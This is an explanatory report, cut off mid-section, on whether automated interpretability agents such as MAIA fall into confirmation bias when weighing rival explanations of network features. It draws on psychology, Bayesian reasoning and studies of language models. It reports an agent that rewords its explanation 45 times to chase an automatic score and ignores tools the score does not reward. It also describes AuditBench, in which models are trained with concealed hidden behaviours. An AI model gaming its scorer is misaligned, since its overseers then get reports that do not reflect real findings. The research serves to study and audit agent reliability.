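# Can Automated Interpretability Agents Avoid Confirmation Bias When Weighing Rival Explanations?

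## How an interpretability agent explains part of a neural network

An interpretability agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments on a neural network to explain what part of it does. The part under study, called the target, may be a single unit, a group of units or the whole network. Such agents belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies networks' internal workings as well as their outputs. This branch exists because engineers design a network's learning procedure but do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. A large network has far too many parts for people to examine by hand, so researchers have given more and more of the work to other models.

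An interpretability agent faces an old problem in experimental science. Several explanations usually fit the first few results, and an investigator who already favours one may not test it rigorously enough.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a unit in a layer of a neural network that produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Researchers say the neuron responds, or fires, when its activation is high. A vision model takes an image as input, while a language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or word fragments.

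Explaining a network neuron by neuron works badly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several largely unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of neurons. The activations of a layer with 2,000 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mix of the neurons. A feature is a direction meant to represent one concept. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

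Researchers recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature values f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from f. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂), x̂ = W₂f + b₃

The W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most feature values to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder may have 16,000 or 131,000 features, but very few are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied autoencoders in which fewer than 60 were active at a time.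 The features come without labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one means.

A circuit is a larger target, a set of components that together carry out one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Human researchers traced this ability in the small model GPT-2 to 18 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They sorted the heads into six groups by function.

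An explanation of one of these targets is usually a sentence or two of plain English. It may describe the input ("the phrase 'so far'") or the effect on the output ("makes the next word likely to concern applications"). *DAFI*, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), looks for both. Both kinds of explanation must be precise enough to predict results that nobody has seen yet.

### Labelling from a fixed set of examples

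One-shot labelling is the cheaper way to get an explanation. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then showed a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description of the pattern. At about $200 per million features, this is the only approach so far that comes close to covering a whole autoencoder.

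The labelling model gets only 40 snippets, and its label depends heavily on which ones they are. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the examples that activate the feature most strongly are specific but miss its weaker activations, while labels based on examples drawn evenly from the whole range can be too broad to be informative. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked 50 one-shot labels by hand and judged 19 of them faulty. One label described a feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the feature actually responds to nouns about television.

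Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, described one feature as detecting English negative contractions in "n't". Han and colleagues' agent tested "won't" and "don't" and measured no activation. The feature responds to "can't". Both descriptions fit any set of examples in which the only negative contraction is "can't", so distinguishing them requires an input from outside that set.

### The agent loop

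An interpretability agent writes its own such inputs. Most current designs descend from MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. The same group had earlier built a text-only agent. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Gordon (2024) describes how that agent might notice a response to "car" and then try planes and boats. MAIA studies vision models. It consists of GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images, and a library of tools that GPT-4V calls by writing short Python programs. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a run of MAIA on a single neuron.

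1. MAIA usually begins by fetching the 15 images from a large photo collection that activate the neuron most, with everything masked except the regions that matter. Here they showed people in formal dress, and close-ups of chins and necks.
2. It summarises what the images have in common and writes a list of hypotheses: facial expressions, chins, neckties.
3. It designs a test. One tool generates a new image from a written description; another edits an image according to an instruction such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt".
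4. It runs the new images through the vision model and reads off the neuron's activation for each, along with a map of where in the image the response arose. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the activation.
5. It revises the list and tests again.
6. When it is confident, it stops and writes a description and a short label.

The fourth step gives MAIA its advantage over one-shot labelling. The two images in a pair differ mainly in the bow tie, so the rise in activation is evidence that the bow tie caused it. A gallery of well-dressed people cannot provide that evidence. To check the results, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew, and asked human judges which of two descriptions was more accurate. The judges preferred MAIA's description to a one-shot labeller's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. MAIA's developers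 wrote that it still needed human supervision, partly because of confirmation bias.

Later agents still use MAIA's design. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a modified version of MAIA's tool library, and *AnyBottle* (2026) still opens its prompt with "You are MAIA", though it makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds. Others have applied the loop to language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to explain circuit components by writing three to five hypotheses in every round. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

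### Tools and scorers

With language models, agents can also intervene inside the network. The usual tools are these:

- Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on a different prompt, and measures how the model's answer changes.
- Ablation switches a component off and looks for what breaks.
- The logit lens converts a half-finished internal state directly into word predictions, to show what the model would say if it stopped at that layer.
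- Steering turns a feature up or down while the model writes, and compares the text with what it would have written otherwise.

An automatic scorer grades the agent's explanation by measuring how well it predicts when the target responds. In detection scoring, a language model is given the explanation and a batch of text passages, some of which activate the feature, and predicts whether the feature fires on each passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Using both methods is useful because their results can differ. For example, an explanation that names the right token but ignores its context tends to score better on fuzzing than on detection. Paulo and colleagues compared both methods with human ratings of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.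 These correlations are respectable, but a poor explanation could still score well.

Careful explanations can also score lower than simple ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked human interpretability researchers to explain 27 features carefully, including edge cases. Their explanations averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for one-shot labels. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The qualifications seem to make the grading model less accurate.

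It is hard to say how much an agent's experiments improve its explanations. Han and colleagues report large gains over Neuronpedia's labels when the test is to write new text that activates the feature (from 0.12 to 0.67 in one layer of one model), but their agent practises that same task in its loop, and the gains in predicting activations on held-out text are mostly small. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, found that a refined explanation outranked the one-shot label for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. However, their loop produced up to four refined candidates for each label, and a random ranking of five would put a refined one first 80% of the time. In the circuit study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent did about as well as a one-shot system, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent averaged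 81.6% across their scores, against 83.8% for one-shot labels. Running experiments evidently does not guarantee a better explanation, and much depends on which experiments the agent runs and how it interprets the results.

### One feature, three explanations

Suppose that an agent finds a feature in a language model that responds strongly to the sentence "police released the video". Three explanations fit:

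- (A) the feature responds to the word "video";
- (B) it responds to recorded evidence of any kind;
- (C) it responds to legal or police proceedings.

These explanations are rivals because they all fit the results so far but predict different outcomes for some test the agent has not yet run.

| New sentence | A: "video" | B: recorded evidence | C: proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectives studied the video of the robbery. | responds | responds | responds |
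| The band's music video came out on Friday. | responds | silent | silent |
| The insurer asked for the dashcam footage. | silent | responds | silent |
| The judge adjourned the hearing until Monday. | silent | silent | responds |

This case is based on a real one, in which Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent examined a feature that seemed to be about video. The agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word alone would activate the feature, and concluded that the pattern was recorded evidence. As the table shows, if the feature doesn't activate on that test, the result counts against A but doesn't distinguish between B and C.

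Now let the agent lean towards A from the start. The leaning can distort its work at four points in the loop.

Confirmation bias can begin with the choice of a test. An agent with "video" in mind will naturally write more sentences like the one about the detectives. The feature fires every time, and each success makes A look stronger, even though B and C predicted the same results.

The agent has to use judgement to interpret the result, because activations vary in strength. If the music-video sentence produces a tenth of the usual activation, an agent that believes A can count that as a weak response, and one that believes B can dismiss it as noise. For this reason, Rott Shaham and colleagues let MAIA pass its images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which describes them without knowing what the experiments are about.

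Suppose instead that the feature clearly does not activate on music videos. The agent then has to give up A or patch it, for example to "the word 'video' in news reports". Patching is sometimes right (narrowing "n't" to "can't" was a patch), so bad patches are hard to spot. MAIA's prompt may not help, because it instructs the agent to update its hypotheses only when the new activations are higher than the earlier ones, and a failed prediction of A shows up as a low activation.

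The agent's last step is deciding when to stop. MAIA is prompted to give a final description once it is confident after several experiments, but an agent becomes confident early if it runs only tests that the explanation it favours was bound to pass. Stopping late can also make the result worse. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne saw their agent reach a correct explanation, keep refining it and finish with a worse one.

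### What the agents are for

Much of the work in 2026 is still labelling, but people increasingly use the labels to make decisions. Rott Shaham and colleagues had already used MAIA to repair an image classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. MAIA selected 22 neurons that it classed as responding to breed alone, and rebuilding the classifier on those neurons raised its accuracy on images with rearranged backgrounds from 73% to 84%. Goodfire's *You and your research agent* describes an agent that searches a genomics model for features matching known biological concepts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system takes a request such as "explosives", finds features that separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones, and tests whether those features affect the model's refusals.

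*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests an investigator agent on safety auditing. It uses 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. The agent was allowed ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. Part of the problem was the agent's reasoning. Tools that surfaced accurate evidence often failed to help because the agent underused them, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or did not form the right hypothesis from it.

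A wrong explanation does more harm once somebody acts on it. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes agents that trace a model's error to particular internal parts and then edit the model permanently, so a mistaken explanation would lead to a mistaken edit. Monitoring carries a similar risk. A developer who accepts explanation C might use the "video" feature as an alarm for conversations about police matters. If B is correct, the alarm will go off for an insurance claim with dashcam footage and miss a confession that nobody recorded.

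## What confirmation bias means for an agent

Psychologists have applied the term "confirmation bias" to several different habits. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review that work on language models still cites, describes them all as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Nickerson meant only unwitting behaviour, so he did not count a defence lawyer as biased for deliberately collecting only the evidence that helps her case. The bias can also affect true beliefs, by making a person more certain of them than the evidence justifies.

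For an interpretability agent, confirmation bias means choosing, interpreting or weighing evidence in a way that favours the explanation the agent already holds, beyond what the evidence warrants. The final condition matters most because an agent that learns from its experiments will, and should, come to favour some explanation.

### Four faults

When the agent leans towards explanation A, the word "video", this can cause a different fault at each of the four points in the loop. Any of these faults can occur without the others.

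The agent may choose tests that both A and its rivals are bound to pass, such as the sentence about detectives. Nickerson describes experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Extroverts and introverts would have answered some of their questions similarly, and the askers easily took those answers as support for whichever type they had in mind.

An agent that favors explanation A may read unclear results, such as a weak activation, as support for A. In one experiment that Nickerson reviews, two groups watched the same recording of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a privileged background rated her ability above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from an underprivileged background rated it below.

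An agent may keep its belief after the results have turned against it, usually by explaining them away. People can keep a belief even when the original evidence for it has been withdrawn. Ross and his colleagues asked volunteers to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them invented scores, and then admitted that the scores were invented. Volunteers given high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than those given low scores did.

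An agent may also stop as soon as it finds an explanation that fits. Nickerson described this as a related weakness that confirmation bias makes worse, because people often search very little, settle on the first plausible answer and only then start collecting support for it. Stopping early becomes part of the bias when the agent stops after a result that supports its explanation but would have kept investigating after an equally strong result against it, not when it stops only to save money.

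### Anchoring

Anchoring overlaps with these faults. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes it as the tendency of people who work from a starting value to adjust too little away from it. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10, and 45 when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

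A starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8. Their median estimate was 512 when the numbers were written in ascending order and 2,250 when they were written in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) attributes such shortfalls to people adjusting too little before they stop, which closely resembles ending a search once an explanation fits.

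Unlike the number on a wheel, which carries no information about the United Nations, an agent's first hypothesis carries some information because it comes from real activations. A final explanation that resembles the first may therefore only mean that the first was good. For an agent, anchoring means that the conclusion stays closer to the first hypothesis than the evidence justifies. Peterson and DuCharme isolated this effect in people, in a study that Nickerson also reviews. They had participants draw 60 coloured chips and judge which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 chips favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence ended up balanced. Participants still tended to choose the urn that the first 30 had favoured.

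Anchoring in this sense is an outcome that any of the four faults could produce, but the faults can also occur without it. For example, an agent that drops hypothesis A for B in its third round and then defends B regardless of the evidence is biased, even though it gave up its first hypothesis.

### What the evidence warrants

Bayes' rule supplies the standard for how far a result should change a belief. For two rivals A and B and a result D, its odds form is:

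P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the prior odds, or how much more probable A was than B before the test. The middle ratio is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each explanation. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. If several results are independent given each explanation, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the order of the results should make no difference.

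If explanations A and B make a result equally probable, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. An agent that ran only such tests and updated correctly would waste its budget but end no more confident than it began. It would become overconfident if it counted passing these tests as support for its explanation. Some people made this mistake in experiments with coloured beads, becoming more confident in a working hypothesis after drawing a colour that was equally probable whether the hypothesis was true or false.

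The rule also shows why a strong prior is not in itself a bias. Suppose an agent has explained hundreds of features from the same autoencoder, and so has good reason to think A twenty times as likely as B. It tries the music-video sentence and the feature does not activate, as B predicts. If A is true, the feature should activate, but suppose one test in ten would still not activate it, perhaps because the sentence was oddly worded. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, and the odds for A fall from 20 to 2. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of A falls from 95% to 67%, so the agent should still prefer A. A second, independent failure to activate would lower the odds to 0.2, or a probability of 17%, and the agent should then switch to B.

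After the first test that produces no activation, the transcript would show a contrary result and an unchanged answer. This alone doesn't establish confirmation bias, because the agent could keep its answer while becoming less confident in it, and it would be at fault only if its confidence stayed at 95%.

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition under which no single outcome can make B more probable than A. Let a be the probability that the feature responds under A, and b the probability that it responds under B, with a larger than b. The condition holds when the prior probability of A exceeds (1 − b) / (2 − a − b). In the example, a is 0.9 and b is 0, so the threshold is 91%.

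Brody and colleagues go further and argue that seeking evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis can be optimal. In their model, the source that minimises the chance of a wrong choice moves closer to the favoured hypothesis as confidence in it grows. But the model uses quantum probability to describe sources of evidence that have no joint probability distribution. An agent can normally measure a fixed network on two sentences in either order and get the same numbers, so there is little reason to think that the result justifies confirmation bias in such an agent.

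Doubting a single odd result can be right for a related reason. Nickerson mentions radio sources that seemed to be moving apart at more than nine times the speed of light. Physicists kept the speed limit because a mistake in interpreting the observation was far more probable. An agent's tools also fail, and a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a faulty test, so it makes sense to rerun surprising results first. But it would be a mistake to discard them without a rerun, or to repeat a test until it gives a favorable result and report only that attempt.

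### Conditions that look the same in a transcript

An early guess, a run of agreeable tests and a final answer that repeats the guess can have causes other than confirmation bias.

The agent may have seen the answer in its training data. Researchers have published an account of the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to produce "Mary", and a language model trained on that work could repeat it without running any experiments, or run them without letting the results affect its conclusion. A developer can check for this by giving the agent a target that nobody has written about, or by altering the network so that the published account no longer describes it.

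A second possibility is that the agent is trying to maximize its score rather than find the best explanation. If its instructions reward a high score, it may keep "the phrase 'so far'" and drop a fuller explanation because the short one scores better. Nickerson recounts a similar example from Friedrich, in which an employer suspects that extroverts make the best salespeople and looks only at how extroverts perform. This tests her hunch badly, but it is enough if she only wants to avoid hiring poor sellers. If the score is the cause, changing the scorer should change the agent's explanation.

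In a long investigation, an agent can also lose evidence, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A contrary result from the second round may drop out or remain only as a line in a summary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, show how much the form of the record matters. They separate a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations it is worth). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin. But for an observer who started with no preference, one more head raises the estimated chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first case and to only 0.51 in the second.

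Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models either a list of tosses or a summary of the counts, and measured how far new tosses moved their estimates. Sixty-four tosses should carry the weight of 64 tosses in either form. Across the models, they carried the weight of between 20 and 53 as a list, and between 9 and 151 as a summary. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67. An agent that condenses its notes could therefore become too slow or too quick to change its conclusion, without favouring any explanation. Restoring the original results to its context and checking whether the conclusion changes would help to distinguish this from bias.

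Finally, the correct explanation may be missing from the agent's list. If an agent considers only A and C, its odds between them can be exactly right even though the correct explanation is B, that the feature responds to recorded evidence of any kind. Bayes' rule can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of, and Nickerson notes that people often neglect alternatives because none come to mind. If someone adds B to the list, an unbiased agent will shift toward it as the results come in, but a biased agent will resist.

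### Hard cases

Suppose an agent remembers the correct account of a circuit, runs a dozen experiments, ignores the results and reports what it remembered. Any scorer would pass its answer, because the answer is right. Relying on memory is legitimate in itself, since a published finding is evidence and can justify a strong prior. Whether the agent is biased depends on how it would have treated other results. It is biased, and was lucky to be right, if supporting results would have raised its confidence but contrary ones would have left it unchanged. If no result would have changed its confidence, it has a different defect, insensitivity to evidence. This is hardly safer, because the agent would give the same answer about a retrained network in which the circuit had changed.

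*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which concerns people working with AI, uses formal models that represent these defects with separate parameters. The first, λ, sets how much weight all evidence receives. A value of 1 is the Bayesian standard, and the agent that ignores every experiment has a value of 0. The second, q, controls how strongly evidence against the current belief is pulled towards neutral before it counts, and is the only one of the three that describes biased treatment of the evidence. The third, a, describes anchoring. It scales movement away from the opening belief, and values below 1 mean that the person stays too close to it.

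Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes a harder case. An agent finds a security flaw in a software library by sound reasoning. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective, but identifies no error. The agent accepts the warning when it assesses its own reasoning, but keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that this can be a form of competence, even though it looks like clinging to a belief, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment cannot use. A self-assessment that is reliable in general may also be unreliable in the very cases where it conflicts with the conclusion the agent keeps.

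Agolli's argument depends on such hidden signs existing and being accurate, which researchers would have to show for a given agent. Still, it means that overruling a critic is not proof of bias. A warning is evidence about the quality of the agent's reasoning, so the agent should at least recheck its work. Giving praise more weight than an equally reliable warning would suggest bias.

### Can a system without motives be biased?

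People resist contrary evidence partly because being wrong is unpleasant. A language model has no reputation to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no pride. One could object that "confirmation bias" is the wrong term for a model repeating its first guess, since it may just be continuing a pattern in the text.

In psychology, however, confirmation bias has never required a motive. Nickerson distinguished motivated from unmotivated forms and found good evidence for both. Even people with no stake in the hypotheses they were testing showed the bias. He also discussed Evans, who held that people confirm "because they cannot think of the way to falsify". Evans attributed this to a general tendency to think about what is present and overlook what is absent, rather than to self-regard.

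Researchers who study language models usually define the bias by behaviour. In *CoBRA*, a toolkit for controlling the biases of simulated people, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) identify a bias by measurable patterns of response and do not claim that the model's internal states match a human's. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias as a tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt. That definition suits chatbots but is too narrow for an interpretability agent, because the explanation it favours is usually its own earlier guess.

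We can test an agent for confirmation bias even if, as a more serious form of the objection holds, a model has no beliefs and so has nothing to favour. We keep the evidence the same, change only the explanation that the agent has already committed to, and see whether its conclusion changes. If it changes by more than the earlier commitment can justify as evidence, the agent has the defect that matters to anyone relying on its reports.

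The objection is reasonable when applied to remedies. Some advice helps people by making it less embarrassing to be wrong, and it isn't obvious what that advice would change in a model. The fact that people share a bias also doesn't mean that all models do. Liu and colleagues gave four models the same descriptions of a character and tested how the wording of a choice affected their answers. The pattern differed significantly between models.

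### How language models treat evidence after taking a position

The cleanest experiment erases a subject's memory of its own answer, which is impossible with people. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then passed on advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and asked for a final choice. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible, it never changed its mind after neutral or agreeing advice. The visible answer added no information about the city, so this is good evidence that seeing an earlier commitment in itself makes a model less likely to change its mind.

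Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite tendency. The models often overreacted to opposing advice, giving it much more weight than agreeing advice. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × 3/7, so confidence should fall only to about 63%. The same model can thus keep its answer too readily and also lose too much confidence when contradicted. An interpretability agent mostly receives activations rather than explicit disagreement, and this experiment cannot show which tendency would be stronger there.

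Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested belief revision with logic puzzles about invented words, so the model could not answer from memory. After each new fact, the model had to say whether a conclusion still followed. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type, accuracy was significantly higher when the fact supported the model's current "yes" than when the fact defeated it. On puzzles about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 correctly gave up a defeated conclusion only 3.5% of the time, and the gap between the two accuracies was 94 percentage points, compared with 8 points for Gemma-4-12B.

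The gap overstates the case for bias in one respect. A model that ignored every fact would keep answering "yes", and so score perfectly on the supporting facts and zero on the defeating ones. A second question in the same test helps show whether a model noticed the evidence, by asking if each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening but revised its answer after only 20.3% of them, so it usually recognised the evidence against its answer even when it didn't revise. However, the order of the questions also affected the results, and asking about the effect first raised Gemma-4-MoE's gap from zero to 26 points.

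In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning before answering. They first recorded the probability each model gave every option when it answered directly, and treated this as its prior belief. When Mistral-7B began with a strong belief, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and more often ended at the original choice. These are correlations, and a confident model is often right to keep its first answer. More worryingly, when Mistral-7B began confident and wrong, its reasoning seldom corrected the answer. Writing out the reasoning raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 22% to 34%, but lowered it slightly on common-sense questions, from 71% to 69%.

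Researchers can also shuffle the evidence, since order should not matter under Bayes' rule. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one strong item at different positions among ten. In one family of models, the model with the most accurate probabilities had the largest order effect, but it was still small, at about one deciban, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.26. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a larger departure from Bayes' rule in mock trials, where the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, whereas anchoring on the first item would have kept it high.

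Results on numerical anchors also vary. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that an irrelevant number usually pulled the output probabilities of six open models towards it, but by very different amounts. According to earlier work summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models can resist an anchor when they are confident and give way when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. The result can also depend on the experimental set-up. To show this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment by combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers.

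None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and a model's reasoning mode can greatly change the result. Sadhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. On the puzzles about rules and exceptions, thinking cut the gap from 67 points to 1. It also cut the share of conversations in which the model wrongly kept its first answer from 48% to 3%. This is much better than Wan and colleagues' results with smaller models would suggest, possibly because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length.

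Turning on the same thinking mode did not improve the model's choice of tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B discover hidden number rules by proposing examples. Thinking raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but the share of examples that went against its current guess fell from about one in three to one in eight. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a model that has learned to interpret contrary evidence properly may still do little to look for it.

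## Whether interpretability agents hold on to early explanations

Several developers have reported that their interpretability agents settled on an explanation too soon or kept a poor one too long. Most of these reports come from reading transcripts, usually without counting how often this happened. They show that the behaviour occurs, but are much weaker evidence that confirmation bias causes it, because forgotten results, a badly chosen score or a line in the prompt can produce the same behaviour.

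### One striking image

In the earliest of these reports, from 2024, MIT CSAIL wrote that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its initial hypothesis and sometimes drew a conclusion too early from very little evidence. The example Rott Shaham and colleagues published under the heading "Confirmation Bias" looks more like the second fault. MAIA would generate an image that activated the neuron more strongly than the photographs it had started from, and would then assume that this image showed what the neuron responds to. In one run the image was an underwater scene, and MAIA stopped and gave a label that fitted that picture without checking whether a more general label would fit too. The developers wrote that this happened "sometimes" and gave no rate.

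The example shows an agent stopping at the first explanation that fits rather than defending its first hypothesis, since the decisive image came only after MAIA had seen the photographs.

MAIA's instructions may account for part of the problem. The developers asked for the concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron and for a very specific description, and a label copied from the highest-scoring image meets both requests. Once MAIA has fetched the photographs, its experiment log also includes an instruction to continue whenever new activations fall below a threshold. That instruction probably disappears when a new image activates the neuron more strongly than the photographs did. But the developers also told MAIA to finish only after proving its hypothesis in multiple experiments, and it didn't do so in these runs. Removing the threshold message and counting the early stops again would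 show how much of the problem comes from the model.

MAIA decides when to ask the fresh copy of GPT-4V for a blind description of its images. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw it do so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. But a blind description would be most useful when a result seems to confirm what the agent already expects.

MAIA did better when its developers supplied the rival explanation. In the dog-breed task, their prompt defined two kinds of neuron, those that respond to a breed and those that respond to something irrelevant, such as the background. MAIA then often tested all four breeds in different surroundings, and when the top photographs shared a background, it checked whether the background was the cause. This suggests that MAIA may have failed to think of a broader explanation in the underwater case, rather than resisted one. Expectations from training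 may also matter, since the later self-reflective agent did worse on vision models with counter-stereotypical behaviour.

### Forty-five rewordings

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent much better ways to disprove its own explanations. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and explained features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. With its main testing tool, it could write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, matched pairs differing only in the element named in the hypothesis, or sentences designed to disprove the hypothesis. It could also sample weaker activations, steer Gemma, and score a draft explanation at any time.

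Even so, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the agent "gets stuck refining bad hypotheses instead of starting over". In their most detailed case, the agent had hypothesized that a feature was polysemantic. It ran five rounds of tests on four different theories. It then reworded its explanation 45 times in a row to gain 2% on the score, and ran no further experiments.

The agent tested four theories before it began rewording, so it did not simply keep its first idea. The 45 rewordings may show it keeping a belief and merely patching it, but they are also what one would expect from an agent trying to raise its score. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that it chased scores when it should have been testing hypotheses. It rarely used the steering tool, because steering results do not improve the detection and fuzzing scores. As they revised its prompts, its explanations became more and more like the one-shot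 labels that the scorer rewarded. They also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result. The script, which had no hypothesis to be biased towards, beat both the agent and the one-shot labels.

An agent in that loop might have abandoned even a good explanation if it trusted the scorer. Human researchers concluded that the same feature responds to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Their explanation held up when they tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, which is worse than guessing.

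The scores for the 27 features on which Parkhamchuk and Payne compared all three methods have to be read with this in mind.

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| One-shot labels | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The human explanations do much worse only when a language model has to apply them to a passage. They almost tie on the embedding score, which measures how close the explanation and the passages are in a space of meanings. The agent and the one-shot labeller each scored higher on 13 features, and their scores across features had a correlation of 0.81, so the two methods did well and badly on much the same features. The agent's average was 2.2 points lower, but that doesn't show whether it weighed its evidence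 fairly. It might have lost those points by holding on to bad explanations, or by finding more accurate ones that the scorer handles poorly.

When the agent refined a correct explanation into a worse one, it did nearly the opposite of anchoring, since holding on to its early explanation would have kept the correct one. Forgetting is a more likely cause. The long runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and Parkhamchuk and Payne saw the agent lose track of early findings as it gave priority to the latest ones. They therefore added one tool for saving observations and another for retrieving them before writing the final explanation. The result consistently improved when the agent retrieved its observations. This is good evidence that forgetting was part of the problem, although score-chasing could also have contributed.

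The agent did not always get stuck on an early explanation. It correctly identified one feature as representing nouns about television, where the one-shot label had tied it to the word "on". When the agent's explanations were wrong, they tended to be too specific, like MAIA's underwater scene.

### When extra rounds add nothing

An agent that stopped learning after its first hypothesis should do no better than a system that never runs later experiments. Haklay and colleagues made roughly this comparison in March 2026, though they were studying how to evaluate agents, not confirmation bias. Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and had to explain components of six circuits that human researchers had already analysed. Two of the circuits complete the sentence about Mary and John, in two different models. The others handle greater-than comparisons, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object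 is in which box. The agent had to write several hypotheses in every round, so it always had rivals to consider.

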